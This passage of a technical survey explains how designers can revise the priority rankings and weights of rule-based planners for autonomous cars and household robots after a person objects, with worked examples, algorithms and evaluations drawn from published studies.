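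In tests with a simulated user, this procedure identified all 36 target rules when it compared every remaining candidate. It needed an average of 6.2 further examples after an initial ten, or 2.5 when it showed only behaviour that was possible in a given environment. Correct answers to the questions about the kind of mistake reduced the number of examples needed by up to 16 per cent. The method suits missing rules and missing exceptions, but it does not include a question for a person who accepts every rule and objects only to their order.

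The model also has to recognise what a person is asking. In the study by Fouilhé and colleagues, the language model identified both the question type and the relevant goal for 91 of 100 randomly chosen questions. Most failures led to an unnecessary request for clarification or a missing explanation. The researchers had switched off the part that writes new temporal-logic goals, so the figure doesn't measure how well the model translates questions into such goals.

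Capturing a rule correctly doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. In *TellOnce* (2026), coding agents whose users had corrected them satisfied 31.6 per cent of the applicable preferences without stored rules, 55.0 per cent when given all the rules as text, and 70.1 per cent when the rules were turned into checks that ran while the agent worked. Agents sometimes acknowledged a correction and repeated it in their plan, but then failed to apply it. This is a reason to put the result of an objection into the planner's costs as well as a language model's instructions.

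Less of this work deals directly with priorities. *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025) uses a language model to recognise instructions to change a task's priority. The planner then adjusts the weight of the affected group of tasks, and the language model asks for any missing information. But unlike an instruction to do a particular task sooner, an objection often doesn't specify what should change.

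QuickLAP handles the harder case by combining what a person does with what they say. Without language, the method changes each weight in proportion to the difference between the corrected trajectory and the robot's own. Applied to the phone call, this would raise the weight on clean floors over a hundred times as much as the weight on interruptions, because the plans differ by 100 on the cleaning rule and by only 0.79 on the interruption rule. (This illustrative calculation gives all the weights the same learning rate.) If the person had said, "Stop interrupting me," this update would mostly raise the wrong weight.

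Abi Nader and colleagues therefore use one language model to identify the features the remark is about, and another to estimate how far each weight should move and how clear the remark was. "Stay away from the cones" produces a large change to one weight, while "Stay away!", said near both a cone and a puddle, produces a smaller change to both. In simulated driving and robot manipulation, the method reduced the error in the learned weights by more than 70 per cent compared with using physical corrections alone. It assumes that the complaint is about weights, so someone first has to rule out other explanations, such as the plastic cup.

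## Turning the objection into a priority edit

Once the designer knows that an objection is about priorities, not a factual error, they still have to choose what to change. If a passenger says that staying in lane should have come before making progress, the designer could reorder the ranks, give staying in lane a larger weight, or change the ranking only on certain roads. Any of these changes can satisfy the passenger in that incident, but they may lead to different behaviour in the next one.

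### Six possible edits

| Edit | When it fits | What the designer still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Rank a pair that was unranked | The rulebook has a gap and the person fills it | Whether the new priority holds everywhere |
| Reverse a ranked pair | The person wants the new order however much the other rule suffers | Where to put the rules that lie between the two |
| Put both rules on one level, with weights | The person would accept a loss on one rule for a large enough gain on the other | The weights, and whether rules in between go above, below or onto that level |
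| Change a weight | The rules already share a level but trade at the wrong rate | The size of the change |
| Insert a new rule | The person's plan is no better under any existing rule | How to measure violations, and the rule's rank |
| Make the ranking depend on context | The person's answer changes with the situation | The exact condition |

Ranking an unranked pair is the mildest edit, because it contradicts nothing in the rulebook and can't create a circular ranking. But it may rank more pairs than the person intended. In Wongpiromsarn's example, the safety of animals and the safety of property are unranked relative to each other. If a designer puts animals first, the animal rule and every rule above it will outrank the property rule and every rule below it. With three rules above animals and four below property, acting on one passenger's remark can set the order of up to 20 pairs.

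How to treat an objection also depends on why the two rules were unranked. *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2022) gives two reasons why a pair might be. An agent may have to act before it knows all of a person's preferences, for example because it has lost contact with its server. Or the two things may have no common standard, like the quality of an apple and the quality of a banana. An objection supplies some of the missing information in the first case, but in the second the person may only have been expressing a preference about one incident, and adding a permanent priority would read too much into it.

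A new rule needs a rank as well as a formula. A strict ranking of n rules has n + 1 places for it, and the lowest place that changes the disputed decision is usually the safest. For example, the passenger who preferred the longer of two detours that differed only in path length may have been worried about a rough road surface. In that case, a rule about surfaces only has to outrank path length. If it were ranked at the top, it could make the car stop at the obstacle to avoid a few metres of gravel.

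Chang and colleagues give examples from driving of rankings that depend on context. An ambulance on duty may rank progress above the rules about road structure, and so drive against traffic for a while. At a busy intersection, where hesitation confuses other drivers, the rules that make a car predictable should move up. A car with weak brakes should give higher priority to keeping its distance.

A conditional ranking, unlike an exception, keeps the lower-ranked rule in force. If the designer ranks an ambulance's progress above the rule about the correct side of the road, the planner returns the ambulance to that side as soon as it can do so without losing progress. If the designer instead exempts ambulances from the rule, the planner no longer counts driving on the wrong side as a violation and may leave the ambulance there longer than necessary.

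Sometimes a ranking needs conditions because a rule is too coarse. In one scenario from Chang and colleagues, several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The default ranking favoured evasive manoeuvres that increased clearance, such as changing lanes, but most human judges wanted the car to hold its course. Ranking predictability above clearance corrected the choice in this scenario. But the researchers suggest that it matters who caused the violation. If so, the designer could split the clearance rule into one for gaps that the car closes and one for gaps that other people close, and wouldn't need a special ranking for pedestrians.

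### Reversing the shopping robot's rules

The shopping robot has only two rules, so if the owner says that the errand should outrank the ban on stealing, only one ranking fits. The robot then rejects every plan that leaves an item behind. It can either buy one item and steal the other or steal both, and it chooses the first because that involves one theft instead of two.

In the dialogue system of Kasenberg and colleagues, the robot described such a trip, paying only for the watch, as an example of a worse plan. After the reversal, it is one of the two best plans. (In the other, the robot pays for the glasses.)

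The owner probably didn't mean this, and a third rule makes it easier to see what they might have meant. Suppose the robot has a credit card and a rule to stay within a budget that covers one item. Its rules, in order, are honesty (1), budget (2) and errand (3). (This extension of the example and the results below are made up for illustration.)

| Plan | Items stolen | Over budget | Items missing |
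|---|---|---|---|
| Buy one item | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Buy both on credit | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Buy one, steal the other | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under this ranking, the robot buys one item. The owner says that the errand should have come before honesty, or "3 over 1". Three rankings satisfy this claim:

| New ranking | Pairs reversed | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 3-1-2: errand, honesty, budget | 2 | Buys both on credit |
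| 2-3-1: budget, errand, honesty | 2 | Buys one, steals the other |
| 3-2-1: errand, budget, honesty | 3 | Buys one, steals the other |

The orders 3-1-2 and 2-3-1 each reverse two pairs of rules, so a designer can't choose between them by picking the smallest change. The robot comes home with a debt under 3-1-2 and with stolen goods under 2-3-1.

Ignoring the owner's literal words allows an even smaller edit, which moves the errand up only one place to give the ranking honesty, errand, budget. This reverses one pair, and the robot again buys both items on credit. The result differs from 3-1-2 only if the card is declined. The robot then brings home one item under this ranking, but under 3-1-2, where the errand comes first, it steals the other as well.

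The designer can find out which ranking the owner wants by asking about specific choices:

- "If the robot has no way to pay for both, should it steal one?" If the owner says no, they don't want the errand above honesty after all.
- "Should it go over budget or leave an item behind?" An owner who would rather leave an item behind, but said yes to stealing, wants 2-3-1. An owner who said no to stealing but would go over budget wants honesty, errand, budget.
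- "Should it go over budget or steal?" The designer needs this question only if the owner has put the errand above both other rules. Going over budget means 3-1-2, and stealing means 3-2-1.

### How many rankings fit one claim

There are n! strict rankings of n rules, and exactly half of them satisfy any one claim of the form "this rule over that one", because swapping the two rules turns each ranking that satisfies the claim into one that doesn't. That leaves n!/2 rankings, which is 3 for three rules and 1,814,400 for ten. Identifying one ranking out of 1,814,400 could take 21 yes-or-no questions, even if they are chosen as efficiently as possible.

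Few passengers would answer 21 questions about one manoeuvre, so in practice the designer has to keep most of the old order. Suppose a person wants the lowest of ten rules to outrank the highest. None of the eight rules in between can stay both below the old highest rule and above the old lowest, so the edit has to reverse at least one pair for each of them, plus the pair the person objected to, or at least nine in total. Nine rankings reverse exactly nine pairs. They differ only in how many of the eight middle rules stay above the promoted rule, so choosing between them takes at most four questions. Swapping the top and bottom rules and leaving the rest in place would reverse 17 pairs.

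If the two rules are next to each other in the ranking, one reversal is enough and only one ranking achieves it. For any other pair, more than one ranking achieves the smallest change.

### Re-ranking the overtaking car

In the overtaking example of Halder and colleagues, a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle, and progress and lane keeping are adjacent in the priority order. If a passenger says that lane keeping should outrank progress, the new order is collision, lane keeping, progress, and the weights have to change too. The paper's formula reserves enough binary digits for each rule's largest violation value, which means three digits for progress (0 to 6) and two for lane keeping (0 to 3). Progress, now last, gets a weight of 1, lane keeping gets 2³ = 8, and collision gets 2⁵ = 32.

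| Trajectory | Collision | Lane | Progress | Old total | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | 0 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| a | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 17 |
| c | 0 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 25 |
| d | 1 | 0 | 4 | 48 | 36 |

The new totals are calculated from their formula. Trajectory e, which was fourth out of five, is now the best, so the car waits behind the broken-down vehicle until the vehicle is gone or there is room to pass within the lane. A passenger who objected to a brief lane crossing may not have expected this.

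If the designer had only swapped the old weights, giving lane keeping 4 and progress 1, b and e would tie at 5 and the planner would have no basis for choosing between them.

### A weight chosen from one incident

A designer might instead keep the progress weight at 1 and raise the lane weight, w, until the car does what the passenger wanted. Passing on trajectory b has a total penalty of w + 1 and waiting has a penalty of 5, so the planner chooses to wait once w is more than 4. The designer sets w to 5, replays the incident and sees the car wait.

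On another road, passing might violate lane keeping by 1 and progress by 0, while waiting violates progress by 6. With a lane weight of 5, the weighted totals are 5 for passing and 6 for waiting, so the car leaves its lane. With the same weight, the car follows the passenger's objection on the first road but not on this one. For lane keeping to come first in every case, its weight must exceed 6, because one step of lane violation may have to outweigh the largest possible progress violation.

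The weight can also be too large. A swerve that avoids a collision could add 3w for lane keeping and 6 for progress. The total, 3w + 6, has to stay below 32, the weight for a collision, so w has to be less than about 8.7. With a weight of 9, the total is 33, and the planner would choose a collision with no other violations over the swerve. The only whole numbers that reproduce the new ranking are 7 and 8, unless the designer raises the collision weight too.

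But a weight of 5 may still be right. The passenger may want the car to wait in the original incident and to pass on the other road, where it would lose more progress by waiting. Any weight between 4 and 6 gives that result, but no strict ranking does. The designer can describe the other road to the passenger and ask what the car should do there. If the passenger wants it to stay in its lane however long the wait, reversing the pair is the right edit. If they want it to pass, the two rules belong on the same level, and further questions can narrow the range of weights.

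### When no reordering is enough

In *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012) studied when someone can change a conclusion by changing only the priorities among rules. They worked in defeasible logic, a formal system in which a rule's conclusion can fail if a stronger rule contradicts it. They note that ordinary citizens can't change the law, but can argue that one norm rather than another applies to their case.

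In one of their examples, a couple who both have cystic fibrosis want medical help to have a healthy child. An Italian law allows assisted reproduction only for sterile people, and the couple are not sterile, but standard medical practice in 15 European countries would allow it. The Italian judge ranks the law above the medical practice and refuses. The European Court of Human Rights reverses only that ranking, without changing any facts or rules, and the couple win.

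According to the researchers, both courts rely on the principle that a rule from a higher source prevails, but they disagree about which source is higher. The European court also uses the principle that a more specific rule overrides a general one. A third traditional principle is that a newer rule overrides an older one. A designer could use principles like these to give reasons for a priority edit, but would still need a way to decide when they conflict.

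Governatori and colleagues proved that deciding whether a change of priorities can alter a given conclusion is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. They also proved that sometimes no change of priorities can alter the conclusion. The difficulty comes from chains of rules, where one rule's conclusion is a condition of the next. For example, if a conclusion requires both a statement and its opposite, no ranking lets the rules establish both.

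The problem is easier in minimum-violation planning if the designer has a list of possible plans and their violation costs, because changing the priorities doesn't change those costs. Comparing gains and losses shows whether some ordering prefers the person's plan to the robot's. A simple procedure then checks whether a strict ranking exists under which no other plan on the list beats it:

1. Find a rule on which no remaining plan does better than the person's plan.
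2. Put that rule next in the ranking, and remove the plans that do worse on it.
3. Repeat until no other plans or no rules remain. If other plans remain but every unused rule favours at least one of them, no strict ranking works.

If the compromise plan has costs of (6, 6) and the other two have costs of (0, 10) and (10, 0), the procedure stops at the first step because, on each rule, one of the other plans has a lower cost.

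### Fitting a ranking to many judgments

The same procedure works for judgments from different incidents. Each judgment consists of a plan that someone preferred and a plan they rejected. The designer looks for a rule on which the preferred plan is never worse, ranks it next, sets aside the judgments in which the preferred plan does better on that rule, and repeats the search with the rest. If the rules are weighted instead of ranked, a linear program can find weights that satisfy the inequalities from all the judgments or show that none exist.

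Real judgments often contradict each other, so the designer may have to look for the ranking that agrees with as many as possible. Trying every order quickly becomes impractical as the number of rules grows. However, the judgments that are still undecided depend only on which rules the designer has already ranked, not on their order, so an algorithm can work through sets of rules instead. For ten rules, there are 1,024 sets, compared with 3,628,800 orders.

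In *Learning Optimal and Near-Optimal Lexicographic Preference Lists*, Moussa and Liu (2019) found the best list exactly using dynamic programming, the general technique behind this shortcut. They also built a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate lists. Its lists came very close to the best ones and predicted new preferences more accurately than lists from a simple greedy method.

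Learning a ranking of the rules may not require a judgment on every pair. *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences*, a 2010 paper on choosing which pairs to ask about, explains why. Any n different pairs drawn from n items contain a loop, so some combinations of answers would be circular, and no ranking could produce them. Because of this limit, a learner that sees randomly chosen pairs needs a number of answers roughly proportional to the number of items. For 200 driving rules, that is far fewer than the 19,900 answers needed to cover every pair.

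People also reveal preferences when they choose something without mentioning what they rejected. *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences* (2022) covers this case. For ordinary lexicographic orders, a computer can find the best fit to a set of choices in polynomial time. The paper's upper bound on the number of choices needed grows logarithmically with the number of attributes. The paper also gives an algorithm for lists in which several attributes share a level.

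These results are encouraging, but an objection to a plan often contains less information than an answer about two rules, because it may not specify which of several gains should outrank a loss.

### Swapping groups of rules

Chang and colleagues use 19 driving rules, which allow more than 10³⁵ possible priority orders, including partial ones. To reduce the problem, they sort the rules into seven groups by function and change only the order of the groups.

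Their algorithm starts with the existing order and a set of trajectory pairs that people have judged. It counts how often the order agrees with those judgments, then tries swapping each pair of groups. It keeps the swap that improves agreement the most and repeats from the new order until no swap helps. A more cautious version swaps only neighbouring groups, which suits a designer who trusts most of the original order.

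In the researchers' test, the group of safety-critical rules stayed at the top and the algorithm rearranged the four groups below it, trying six swaps in each round. It finished within two rounds, and its final order agreed with the judges as often as the best possible order did. Four groups have only 24 possible orders, so a designer could have tried them all. With more groups, a greedy search like this can get stuck at an order that no single swap improves, even though two swaps together would.

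The algorithm isn't suitable for a single objection, because every exchange that satisfies the objection gets a perfect score, and the algorithm keeps whichever one it tried first. Exchanging the first and last of four groups also reverses the order of five pairs of groups and moves every rule in both groups, including rules that nobody mentioned. The designer should therefore add the objection to a collection of earlier judgments, including cases where people were content with what the car did. An exchange that satisfies the new objection but contradicts many earlier judgments would then score badly.

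### Learning weights from behaviour

Instead of objecting, a person can demonstrate what the agent should have done. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) presents an algorithm that infers the norm weights that best explain a person's behaviour when norms conflict. The norms themselves must be supplied in advance.

For each state, the algorithm compares two sets of probabilities. One set, P, describes the demonstrator and gives equal probability to every action that the demonstrator took there at least once. The other, Q, is a prediction from the current weights. As in Bobu and colleagues' model of physical corrections, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(−β × expected violation cost). The difference between the two is their relative entropy:

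D = sum over actions of P(action) × log[P(action) / Q(action)]

If the demonstrator always went north in some state, D is 0 when the weights predict north with certainty and about 0.69 when they give it a probability of one half. The algorithm adds up D over the states the demonstrator is expected to visit, counting later ones less, and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the total. The weights can't be negative and must sum to one.

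Kasenberg and Scheutz tested this on a grid of three by three cells. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner. One norm is to be always in the "good" cell at the top left, and another is never to be in the "bad" cell, which lies directly between the two. Each move succeeds 80 per cent of the time and otherwise takes the agent in one of the other directions. The best route depends on the weight for avoiding the bad cell divided by the weight for being in the good cell. (The last two columns are calculated from the published weights.)

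| Best behaviour | Range of ratios | Actual ratio | Learned ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight through the bad cell | Below 1.82 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Go through the centre | 1.82 to 9.5 | 3 | 2.08 |
| Go round by the right-hand side | 9.5 to 14 | 11.5 | 10.95 |
| Ignore the good cell | Above 14 | 15.7 | No weight on the good cell |

In the first three cases, the learned weights reproduced the demonstrator's policy exactly, even in cells where the algorithm had not seen the demonstrator act. The researchers also included two misleading norms, to avoid the good cell and to stay in the bad one, but the algorithm gave these almost no weight. In the last case, the algorithm found the right general behaviour but chose some wrong actions, possibly because β was too small.

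The algorithm recovered the type of behaviour but not the exact weights, as Kasenberg and Scheutz expected. Ratios of 2.08 and 3 lead to the same route on this grid, so the demonstrations can't distinguish them. On a different grid, where the best route changed at a ratio of 2.5, the two ratios would lead to different routes. The lane weight of 5 has the same problem, and in both cases more varied demonstrations narrow the range of possible weights.

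The test favoured the algorithm because the demonstrations came from the researchers' own planner, which follows its weights perfectly, whereas human demonstrators would make mistakes. Each demonstration consisted of ten episodes of ten steps. Like the planner, the algorithm takes time exponential in the number of norms, which Kasenberg and Scheutz say makes it impractical for real systems. They suggest that an agent could invent new dilemmas and put them to a person, which would probably provide more information per answer than waiting for conflicts to occur.

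### Learning the rules and their order together

The methods above assume that the designer already has the right rules. Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, instead learn the goals and their order together. In their example, a robot bee pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. Its owner most wants it to pollinate tulips first and then another kind of flower. Pollinating only tulips, or two kinds of flower starting with daisies or orchids, is also acceptable, but the owner doesn't rank these two outcomes against each other. Everything else comes last. The learner has to infer these categories from pairs of flower sequences, with each pair labeled to show whether the owner prefers one, is indifferent or can't compare them.

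The result is a preference automaton, which reads a sequence step by step and ends in a state with a rank. To build it, the algorithm first groups the sequences the owner considers equally good and works out their order. It then makes a tree in which sequences with the same beginning share a branch. Finally, it merges states of the tree one pair at a time, rejecting any merge that would give one state two ranks. Merging lets the automaton rank sequences the owner never saw.

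Finding the smallest automaton that fits an arbitrary set of comparisons is NP-complete. But Rahmani and Fu proved that their algorithm finds the correct one in polynomial time if the comparisons cover all the distinctions it needs. They tested this on random sets of sequences, ten sets of each size. They compared each sequence with a third of the others in one experiment and with half in another.

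| Sequences in the set | Correct automata, one third compared | Correct automata, half compared |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 100 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 200 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 400 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 700 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Comparing each of 200 sequences with half of the others takes about 10,000 comparisons, and even the smallest sets, which nearly always failed, needed several hundred. No owner would make that many comparisons after a disappointing trip round the garden. Rahmani and Fu propose choosing the questions carefully as future work, which should require far fewer comparisons than asking random ones. Their current algorithm also starts from scratch with each new comparison, so a designer who receives objections one at a time would have to relearn the whole automaton after each one.

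## Testing the edit in situations the person did not consider

A passenger who asks a car to put lane keeping above progress has usually seen one manoeuvre on one road, but the car will apply the new ranking on every road. Before releasing the change, the designer needs to know whether the new ranking contradicts itself, whether it reverses choices that people have already approved, and whether the passenger would accept its results in situations they haven't seen. The designer can check the first two by logic and calculation, but needs people's judgments for the third.

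### Contradictions

A rulebook's priorities can contradict each other because they form chains. If avoiding collisions outranks clearance and clearance outranks lane keeping, adding a priority that ranks lane keeping above avoiding collisions makes the order circular. This can't happen in a strict ranking, because it is just a list.

Under the definition that Censi and colleagues use, a circle of priorities is allowed and gives all three rules equal rank. Software that stores each priority as an arrow between two rules could therefore accept the new arrow without a warning. This would be dangerous because rules of equal rank can't outweigh each other, so the planner would no longer prefer swerving out of the lane to staying in it and colliding. Before adding "A outranks B", the designer should check that B doesn't already outrank A, either directly or through other rules.

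Contradictions between edits are harder to find when each edit applies only under certain conditions. For example, one edit might rank progress above predictability for ambulances on duty, and another might rank predictability above progress at busy intersections. Each is consistent by itself, but they contradict each other when an ambulance on duty reaches a busy intersection. The designer has to check every combination of conditions that can occur together.

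### Edits that keep earlier comparisons

Censi and colleagues proved that some edits preserve every strict comparison. If one outcome was strictly better than another before the edit, it is still strictly better afterwards. The theorem covers three operations:

- ranking two rules that were unranked, as long as this doesn't create a circle
- merging rules of equal rank into one rule, for example by adding them with positive weights
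- adding a new rule below all the existing ones

If x is strictly better than y, it stays better after an unranked pair is ranked, because each of x's losses already has a gain ranked above it and the new priority doesn't remove any existing priorities. This holds even if the new priority also orders many other pairs, as putting animals above property did.

Merging works for a similar reason. If x does worse than y on one of the merged rules, x must already do better on some higher rule, which merging doesn't affect. If x does no worse on any of the merged rules and better on at least one, x also does better on the merged rule. This requires the merged violation to rise whenever one of its parts rises and the others stay the same. Using the worst violation as the merged violation fails this condition. If two plans both violate one rule by 5, and violate another by 1 and 3, the worst violation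 is 5 for both, so the merged rule ranks them equally even though one plan is better.

A rule at the bottom can break ties, but it can't overturn a strict comparison, because the better outcome is already ahead on a higher-ranked rule. The shopping robot's rules don't distinguish between buying the glasses and buying the watch, so an owner who prefers the watch can add a bottom-ranked rule favoring it without changing any comparison between theft and honesty.

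If the available plans stay the same, every plan that is best after one of these edits was already among the best before it. In the example with four ways past an obstacle, ranking lane keeping against clearance can eliminate one of the two best trajectories, but it can't make any of the others best.

The edits covered by the theorem preserve every strict ranking already in the rulebook, so they cannot satisfy an objection if the rulebook ranks the robot's plan strictly above the plan the person wanted. They can help only when the two plans were tied or incomparable.

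The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the car will keep making every choice people have approved. Suppose a passenger was happy when the car crossed the lane boundary to leave more room, although the rulebook left that trajectory incomparable with one that stayed in the lane and left less room. If the designer later ranks lane keeping above clearance, the car will stay in the lane. No existing strict comparison has changed, but the car no longer does what the passenger liked. The designer should therefore save approved choices and replay them after each edit, as programmers rerun old tests after changing a program.

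Neither reversing a ranked pair nor adding a rule higher up has this kind of guarantee. A new rule at the top decides every comparison between outcomes that differ on it, regardless of how the old rulebook ranked them. A new rule in the middle can reverse the order of two outcomes that previously differed only on a rule below it.

Leaving a new rule unranked is a risky compromise. Censi and colleagues show that it can make previously ranked outcomes incomparable. Suppose the vacuum robot gets a privacy rule that nobody ranks against the cleaning rule. Cleaning a room with the camera on used to rank above leaving it dirty with the camera off. Now neither plan ranks above the other, and if the designer later merges the two rules, either could rank higher depending on the weights.

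### The effect of swapping two neighbouring rules

Many objections do require a reversal, and in a strict ranking the designer can work out exactly what it changes. Suppose the designer swaps two neighbouring rules, A and B. For any two plans, there are four cases (derived here from the definition of a strict ranking):

- If the plans differ on a rule above A and B, that rule decides the comparison both before and after the swap.
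- If they tie on every higher rule and also tie on A or B, the swap makes no difference, because at most one of the two rules can separate them.
- If they tie on every higher rule, and A and B favour the same plan, that plan wins in either order.
- If they tie on every higher rule, and A and B favour different plans, the comparison flips.

The overtaking example of Halder and colleagues has five trajectories and therefore ten pairs. Swapping the priorities of progress and lane keeping reverses the order of only three pairs, those that compare e, which stays in its lane, with a, b and c. This moves e from fourth place to first. The other seven pairs keep their order because the collision rule decides the four that include d, and a, b and c tie on progress.

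A similar condition applies when the designer moves one rule up past several others. The ranking of two plans reverses if they tie on every rule above the promoted rule's new position, and the plan that does better on the promoted rule does worse on the highest-priority passed rule where the two differ. Moving the rule past more of the others leaves fewer rules above it, so more comparisons can change.

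An exact test can also determine whether the swap changes the best plan, which is what the designer mostly cares about. The planner first applies every rule above A and B. If one of the remaining plans has the lowest possible violation of both A and B, the swap doesn't affect the choice. Otherwise, it always does. For example, one rule might require a car to leave a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle, and the other might require it to stay in its lane. A car with room to do both does so whichever rule comes first. On a narrower road, it can't satisfy both rules, so their order determines what it does.

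In ordinary traffic, plans often tie on the higher rules because most reasonable plans do not violate the collision rules at all. Swapping two lower rules therefore has most of its effect there. In an emergency, the available plans usually differ on some higher rule, so the swap makes no difference. Grouping violation amounts into bands creates more ties, so the same swap has an effect in more situations.

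### Why a change of weight has wider effects

With weights, plans don't have to tie on anything for an edit to reverse their order. Suppose plan x has a lower weighted total than plan y, and the designer raises the weight of one rule r by Δ. The order flips when

Δ × (r(x) − r(y)) > W(y) − W(x)

where W is the old total. Any plan that did worse on the reweighted rule can lose its lead, whatever other rules gave it that lead. On a level with ten rules, swapping two neighbours in a strict ranking would change the order of one pair, but raising one weight changes the rate at which that rule trades against each of the other nine.

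The vacuum robot illustrates the problem. If the designer raises its weight on interruptions from 5 to 127, the person has judged only the trade-off between interruptions and damage to the robot, but the new weight also changes the trade-off between interruptions and dirt. At the old weight, the robot would make one time step of noise during a conversation to clean a room that would otherwise stay dirty for six steps. At the new weight, it wouldn't do so even if the room would otherwise stay dirty forever, because that costs only 100. (These figures are calculated from the weights and discount of Kasenberg and Scheutz.)

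Priority levels limit such side effects. If the collision rule is on a higher level, changing the weights below it cannot affect a comparison that the collision rule decides. The designer still has to test the edited rule against every other rule on its own level, including those the person never mentioned.

### Do people want the same priorities everywhere?

These calculations show what changes, but not whether people would like the result. The most relevant data come from *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021), in which 65 people compared pairs of videos of a simulated car. Each pair showed the car handling the same traffic scenario in two ways, and the judges chose the more reasonable one. The dataset has 92 scenarios, 1,682 pairs and 40,560 judgments. Each judge reported having driven more than 20,000 miles in North America.

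To combine the judgments, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each video a score based on how often people preferred it to others. They then tested a rulebook of 14 rules that experts had written without seeing the data. A small decision tree, trained on the data, handled the pairs that the rulebook left incomparable. The combination agreed with the group's preference in 78.4 per cent of pairs. The table shows how this depended on how strongly the judges agreed with each other. (The first column is converted from the paper's measure of agreement.)

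| Judges on the larger side | Pairs | Rulebook agreed with the group |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 57.4% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 66.2% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 72.4% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 75.4% |
| Over 90% | 763 | 86.8% |

The median judge agreed with the group only about 84 per cent of the time, so even a ranking that matched the group perfectly would differ from a typical judge's choice about one time in six. But differences between people can't explain all the rulebook's errors, because its choice was still wrong in about 13 per cent of the pairs (roughly 100) on which more than nine in ten judges agreed.

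Chang and colleagues used the same data to test whether priorities should depend on the situation. Their rulebook, with one ranking for all scenarios, agreed with the group in 80.9 per cent of pairs. They then fitted a separate ranking to each scenario by swapping groups of rules. Agreement rose to 85.1 per cent when they swapped only neighbouring groups, and to 86.0 per cent when they allowed any swap. They conclude that people's preferences depend on context.

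The improvement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers appear to have tuned and scored the priorities on the same judgments. They kept separate test data when they tuned the parameters of individual rules, such as clearance thresholds, but they describe no such separation for the priorities, and the 86.0 per cent equals the best result that an exhaustive search of all possible priority orders could find.

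The gain is small for each scenario. If the comparison used all 1,682 pairs, five percentage points is about 84 pairs, or less than one extra pair for each of the 92 scenarios. The method could choose the best of 24 priority orders for each scenario using only about 18 pairs, so it could fit noise. Some of the gain would probably appear even if everyone wanted the same priorities in every scenario. Separate rankings for 92 scenarios also don't determine which ranking the car should use in a new one.

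A better test would group scenarios by something the car can recognise, such as pedestrians walking towards it, then tune the ranking on some scenarios in the group and score it on the others. Helou and colleagues separated whole scenarios this way when they tested their trained models. Chang and colleagues used the same split to tune parameters. The tuning raised accuracy from 80.9 to 81.8 per cent, a gain smaller than the variation between test runs.

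Individual cases are better evidence that context matters. In one case from Chang and colleagues, pedestrians walked up close to the car, and ranking predictability above clearance produced the steady course that most judges wanted. If the designer made that ranking permanent, the car would also hold its course in some cases where it had caused the small gap itself by driving too close to someone. The judges' answers about approaching pedestrians don't show they would want this.

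In another case, the size of the violation mattered. Helou and colleagues showed 14 judges a car that passed much too close to a vehicle on its right, and an alternative in which it strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 preferred the alternative, although the rulebook ranked staying on the correct side above keeping clearance. Reversing the order of the two rules would correct this case, but the car could then drive far into the oncoming lane to gain a few centimetres of clearance. The researchers suggest ignoring violations of the higher rule below some threshold, which they would learn from data.

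The dataset covers only two small road networks in sunny weather, without traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the other road users don't react to the car. The videos sometimes made it hard to see whether a collision had occurred, and people can't easily judge speed or comfort from a simulation. The researchers also chose scenarios that bring rules into conflict, so the error rates don't measure how often a passenger would disagree with the car on an ordinary journey.

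### Experts on passing a cyclist

In the interview study *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) showed 18 experts on automated vehicles a car behind a cyclist who was travelling at half the car's speed. A solid double yellow line prohibited crossing into the other lane, which was empty, and the passenger was on the way to an important meeting.

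Only one expert, who specialised in law, said that the car should stay behind the cyclist, while several others said it should overtake. Across the interviews, the experts consistently put safety first, but they were generally willing to accept a violation of traffic law that kept everyone safe and avoided problems such as a long delay.

Although the experts agreed about safety, they still disagreed about what the car should do. Some thought it was safer to stay behind the cyclist and avoid a risky manoeuvre. Others thought following could be less safe because it would disrupt traffic or increase the driver's workload. Some also thought a car close behind would make the cyclist uncomfortable. A designer who ranks safety first still has to decide which of these risks the safety rules measure.

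Suryana and colleagues conclude that fixed hierarchies of reasons are hard to implement and recommend flexible decision-making. Their findings also fit a more modest change, in which safety always stays at the top and only the order of the lower rules depends on the situation. Chang and colleagues' scenario-specific rankings already work this way.

The study can't show how common these opinions are, because the questions about the cyclist were mainly about what would happen next, and only some experts volunteered what should happen. The experts also made different assumptions about the law. One said that British drivers may overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 miles per hour, so in his view overtaking didn't require a violation.

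Helou and colleagues collected judgments about finished manoeuvres, Chang and colleagues fitted rankings to those judgments, and Suryana and colleagues recorded experts' reasons. None of the three groups asked people to change a ranking and then judge its results in situations they hadn't seen. The experiments with explanations by Kasenberg, Sukkerd and their colleagues didn't test this either.

A suitable experiment would let each participant object to one manoeuvre and choose an edit to the ranking. The researchers would then find new scenarios in which the old and edited rankings lead to different manoeuvres, and ask the participant which manoeuvre they prefer without revealing which ranking produced it. A second group, who had made no edits, could judge the same pairs. If both groups preferred the manoeuvres from the edited rankings, those rankings would probably be better in general,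 but if only the people who made the edits preferred them, the edits would reflect personal taste.

### A test procedure

Until someone runs such an experiment, a designer has to test each edit separately. Suppose, for example, that a car crosses a solid line to pass a delivery van, and the passenger says it should have waited, so the designer moves lane keeping above progress.

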